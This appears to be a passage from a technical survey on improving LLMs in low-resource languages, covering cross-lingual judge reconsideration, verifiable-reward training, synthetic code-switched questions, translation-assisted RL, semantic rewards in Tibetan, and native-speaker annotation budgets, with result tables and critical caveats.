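Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, use a judge's inconsistency across languages to find its mistakes. The judge translates the text into several languages, gives a verdict and a reason in each, and compares the verdicts. If too few match, it reads all the verdicts and reasons and judges again, up to three times. Fu and Lu sampled four languages and required over 80% of language pairs to agree, so all four verdicts had to match.

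The table shows Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy at judging whether answers were right, on three of the six tests. Half the answers were wrong, so a judge that approved everything would score 50%.

| Method | XCOPA (cause and effect) | Wino-X (common sense) | XStoryCloze (stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 58.6% | 67.0% | 74.5% |
| Majority vote across languages | 49.0% | 50.4% | 75.3% |
| Reconsidering in one language | 60.7% | 68.8% | 75.6% |
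| Reconsidering across languages | 63.4% | 72.9% | 78.8% |

On average over the six tests, reconsidering across languages raised scores by 3.7 points, compared with 1.4 for reconsidering in one language. The cross-language method also improved GPT-4.1 by 2 to 3 points on the two tests where Fu and Lu tried it. Voting did badly, which suggests that simply averaging a judge's verdicts in many languages is risky.

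Fu and Lu chose this approach after finding that the judge often reached the right verdict in at least one language when it was wrong in others. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because with only two possible verdicts, four independent guesses include a right one 94% of the time. The results in the table are more convincing, and Fu and Lu also report larger gains in low-resource languages. But the judge makes its own translations. If it misreads a Bodo sentence, it will probably translate the misreading too, and may then make the same mistake in every language. The tests check verdicts against known answers about meaning, so they don't show whether the method helps with judging fluency.

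### Tasks that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can compare the policy's final answer with the correct one, so training doesn't need a judge. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program can often check the language too. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes two models that first went through preference training, which recovered only part of the performance the smaller one had lost earlier. The developers then trained both on arithmetic problems and other checkable tasks, and multiplied the reward by a term for the language and script of the reasoning. Both models learned to reason and answer in Cantonese, and the larger one came within 1.2 points of its earlier benchmark average.

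Most subjects have no ready supply of checkable questions, but developers can make some from ordinary text. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*, removed a phrase from an English passage about cybersecurity and had a model write plausible wrong alternatives. The policy had to pick the phrase that was really there. The researchers translated these questions, and also made versions that mix the two languages, for example with a Swahili passage and English options. These are one model's average scores on three translated cybersecurity tests:

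| Training questions | Korean | Hindi | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ones only | 50.2 | 51.3 | 59.2 | 40.6 |
| Plus English cybersecurity questions | 54.6 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| Plus translated ones | 58.5 | 59.9 | 60.6 | 42.0 |
| Plus mixed-language ones | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 42.8 |

Mixed-language questions worked best in all four languages, but the total gain was 11 points in Korean and only 2 in Swahili. The model's weak Swahili may explain the small gain there, though the gain was also small in Japanese, which the model already knew well.

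Small gains like these may also be chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained the same model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. (They call Greek low-resource, whereas Gureja and colleagues count it as mid-resource.) The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or training recipe. Their set-up differs from Park and colleagues', but a 2-point gain from a single run is weak evidence in either.

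The changes in language and format were much clearer. Before training, the models never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 attempts. After SFT, they reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then cut the share of answers in the wrong format from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards had no such effect. So checkable rewards can reliably fix faults that a program can detect, even when any effect on accuracy is too small to measure.

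*Translate-R1* offers the best test of what happens when a model hardly knows the language. Its developers trained Qwen3-4B in 22 languages on tasks such as mathematics and multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a much larger model that it could ask for translations. These are *Translate-R1*'s results in the group of languages where the model was weakest:

| Version | Mathematics | Multiple-choice questions |
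|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2% | 43.7% |
| Trained without translation | 28.0% | 54.0% |
| Trained to ask for translations when needed | 61.2% | 74.5% |

Training alone barely improved mathematics scores. It added only 2.6 points even in high-resource languages, so the short training may be partly responsible. But the result with translation shows that the model could solve many of these problems once it could read them. Training with a reward can't teach a model to read a language it doesn't know. In two invented languages, made by replacing each English word with a made-up one, training without translation raised mathematics scores only from 6% to 7%.

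Translation works well for exams, where the answer is a number or a letter. In a conversation, someone would also have to translate the reply back into Yoruba, which could introduce translationese. If no available model translates the language well, this approach only moves the problem to the translation step.

### Rewarding closeness to a reference answer

For open-ended tasks, a developer can reward answers that resemble a known good one. This reference answer can be in English, as in Faisal and colleagues' method. The method's advantage over a multilingual reward model also held for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which averaged 80.2 on exam questions when trained with English references and 74.9 when trained with the reward model. But the two versions were trained with different algorithms, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

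The reference can also be in the low-resource language itself, but then the developer could simply use it for SFT. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* compares the two in Tibetan. One model had a short SFT on 5,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on the rest. The other used all the examples for SFT:

| Measure | Full SFT | Short SFT, then reinforcement learning |
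|---|---|---|
| Translation, overlap with references | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Translation, preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Headlines, overlap with references | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Headlines, preferred by GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Chinese reading score after translation training | 41.8 | 47.0 |

Full SFT was better for translation, while reinforcement learning did less damage to the model's Chinese and produced headlines that GPT-5.2 preferred. However, no Tibetan speakers took part, and GPT-5.2's judgments of Tibetan need checking. The reward also depended on a simple check that the output didn't mix languages. In a version that rewarded both overlap and similarity in meaning, removing this check lowered the outputs' similarity to the references from 0.62 to 0.23. The similarity model was trained on paired Chinese and Tibetan sentences, and many smaller languages lack such paired data.

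### How far a small annotation budget goes

Native speakers are the only check that works even when no model knows the language, so it matters how much of their time a developer needs. MENLO's training set has about 100 rated pairs per language variety. The Norwegian speakers who compared answers for Samuel and colleagues took 3 to 4 minutes per pair. At that speed, having three people each rate 100 pairs would take 15 to 20 hours of work in total, although MENLO's detailed grades probably take longer.

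One hundred pairs from a single language may be too few to train a judge for that language, since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000. MENLO's judges started from chat models that could already judge to some extent, and Whitehouse and colleagues pooled nearly 4,700 pairs from all 47 varieties, so each language could benefit from the others. Training on MENLO's English data alone gave poor results in other languages. This suggests that native speakers' ratings help, but the English set was also much smaller, which may also explain the poor results.

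The same 100 pairs are much more useful for testing a judge. If it agrees with the speakers on 70 of them, its true accuracy is probably between about 61% and 79%. That is precise enough to reject a judge that is only guessing or to choose between judges whose accuracy differs by 20 points, but not by 5. A developer could also reserve some of the speakers' time for comparing the policy's answers before and after training, as MENLO did. In a language like Bodo, these two checks would probably prevent more harm than another hundred training examples.
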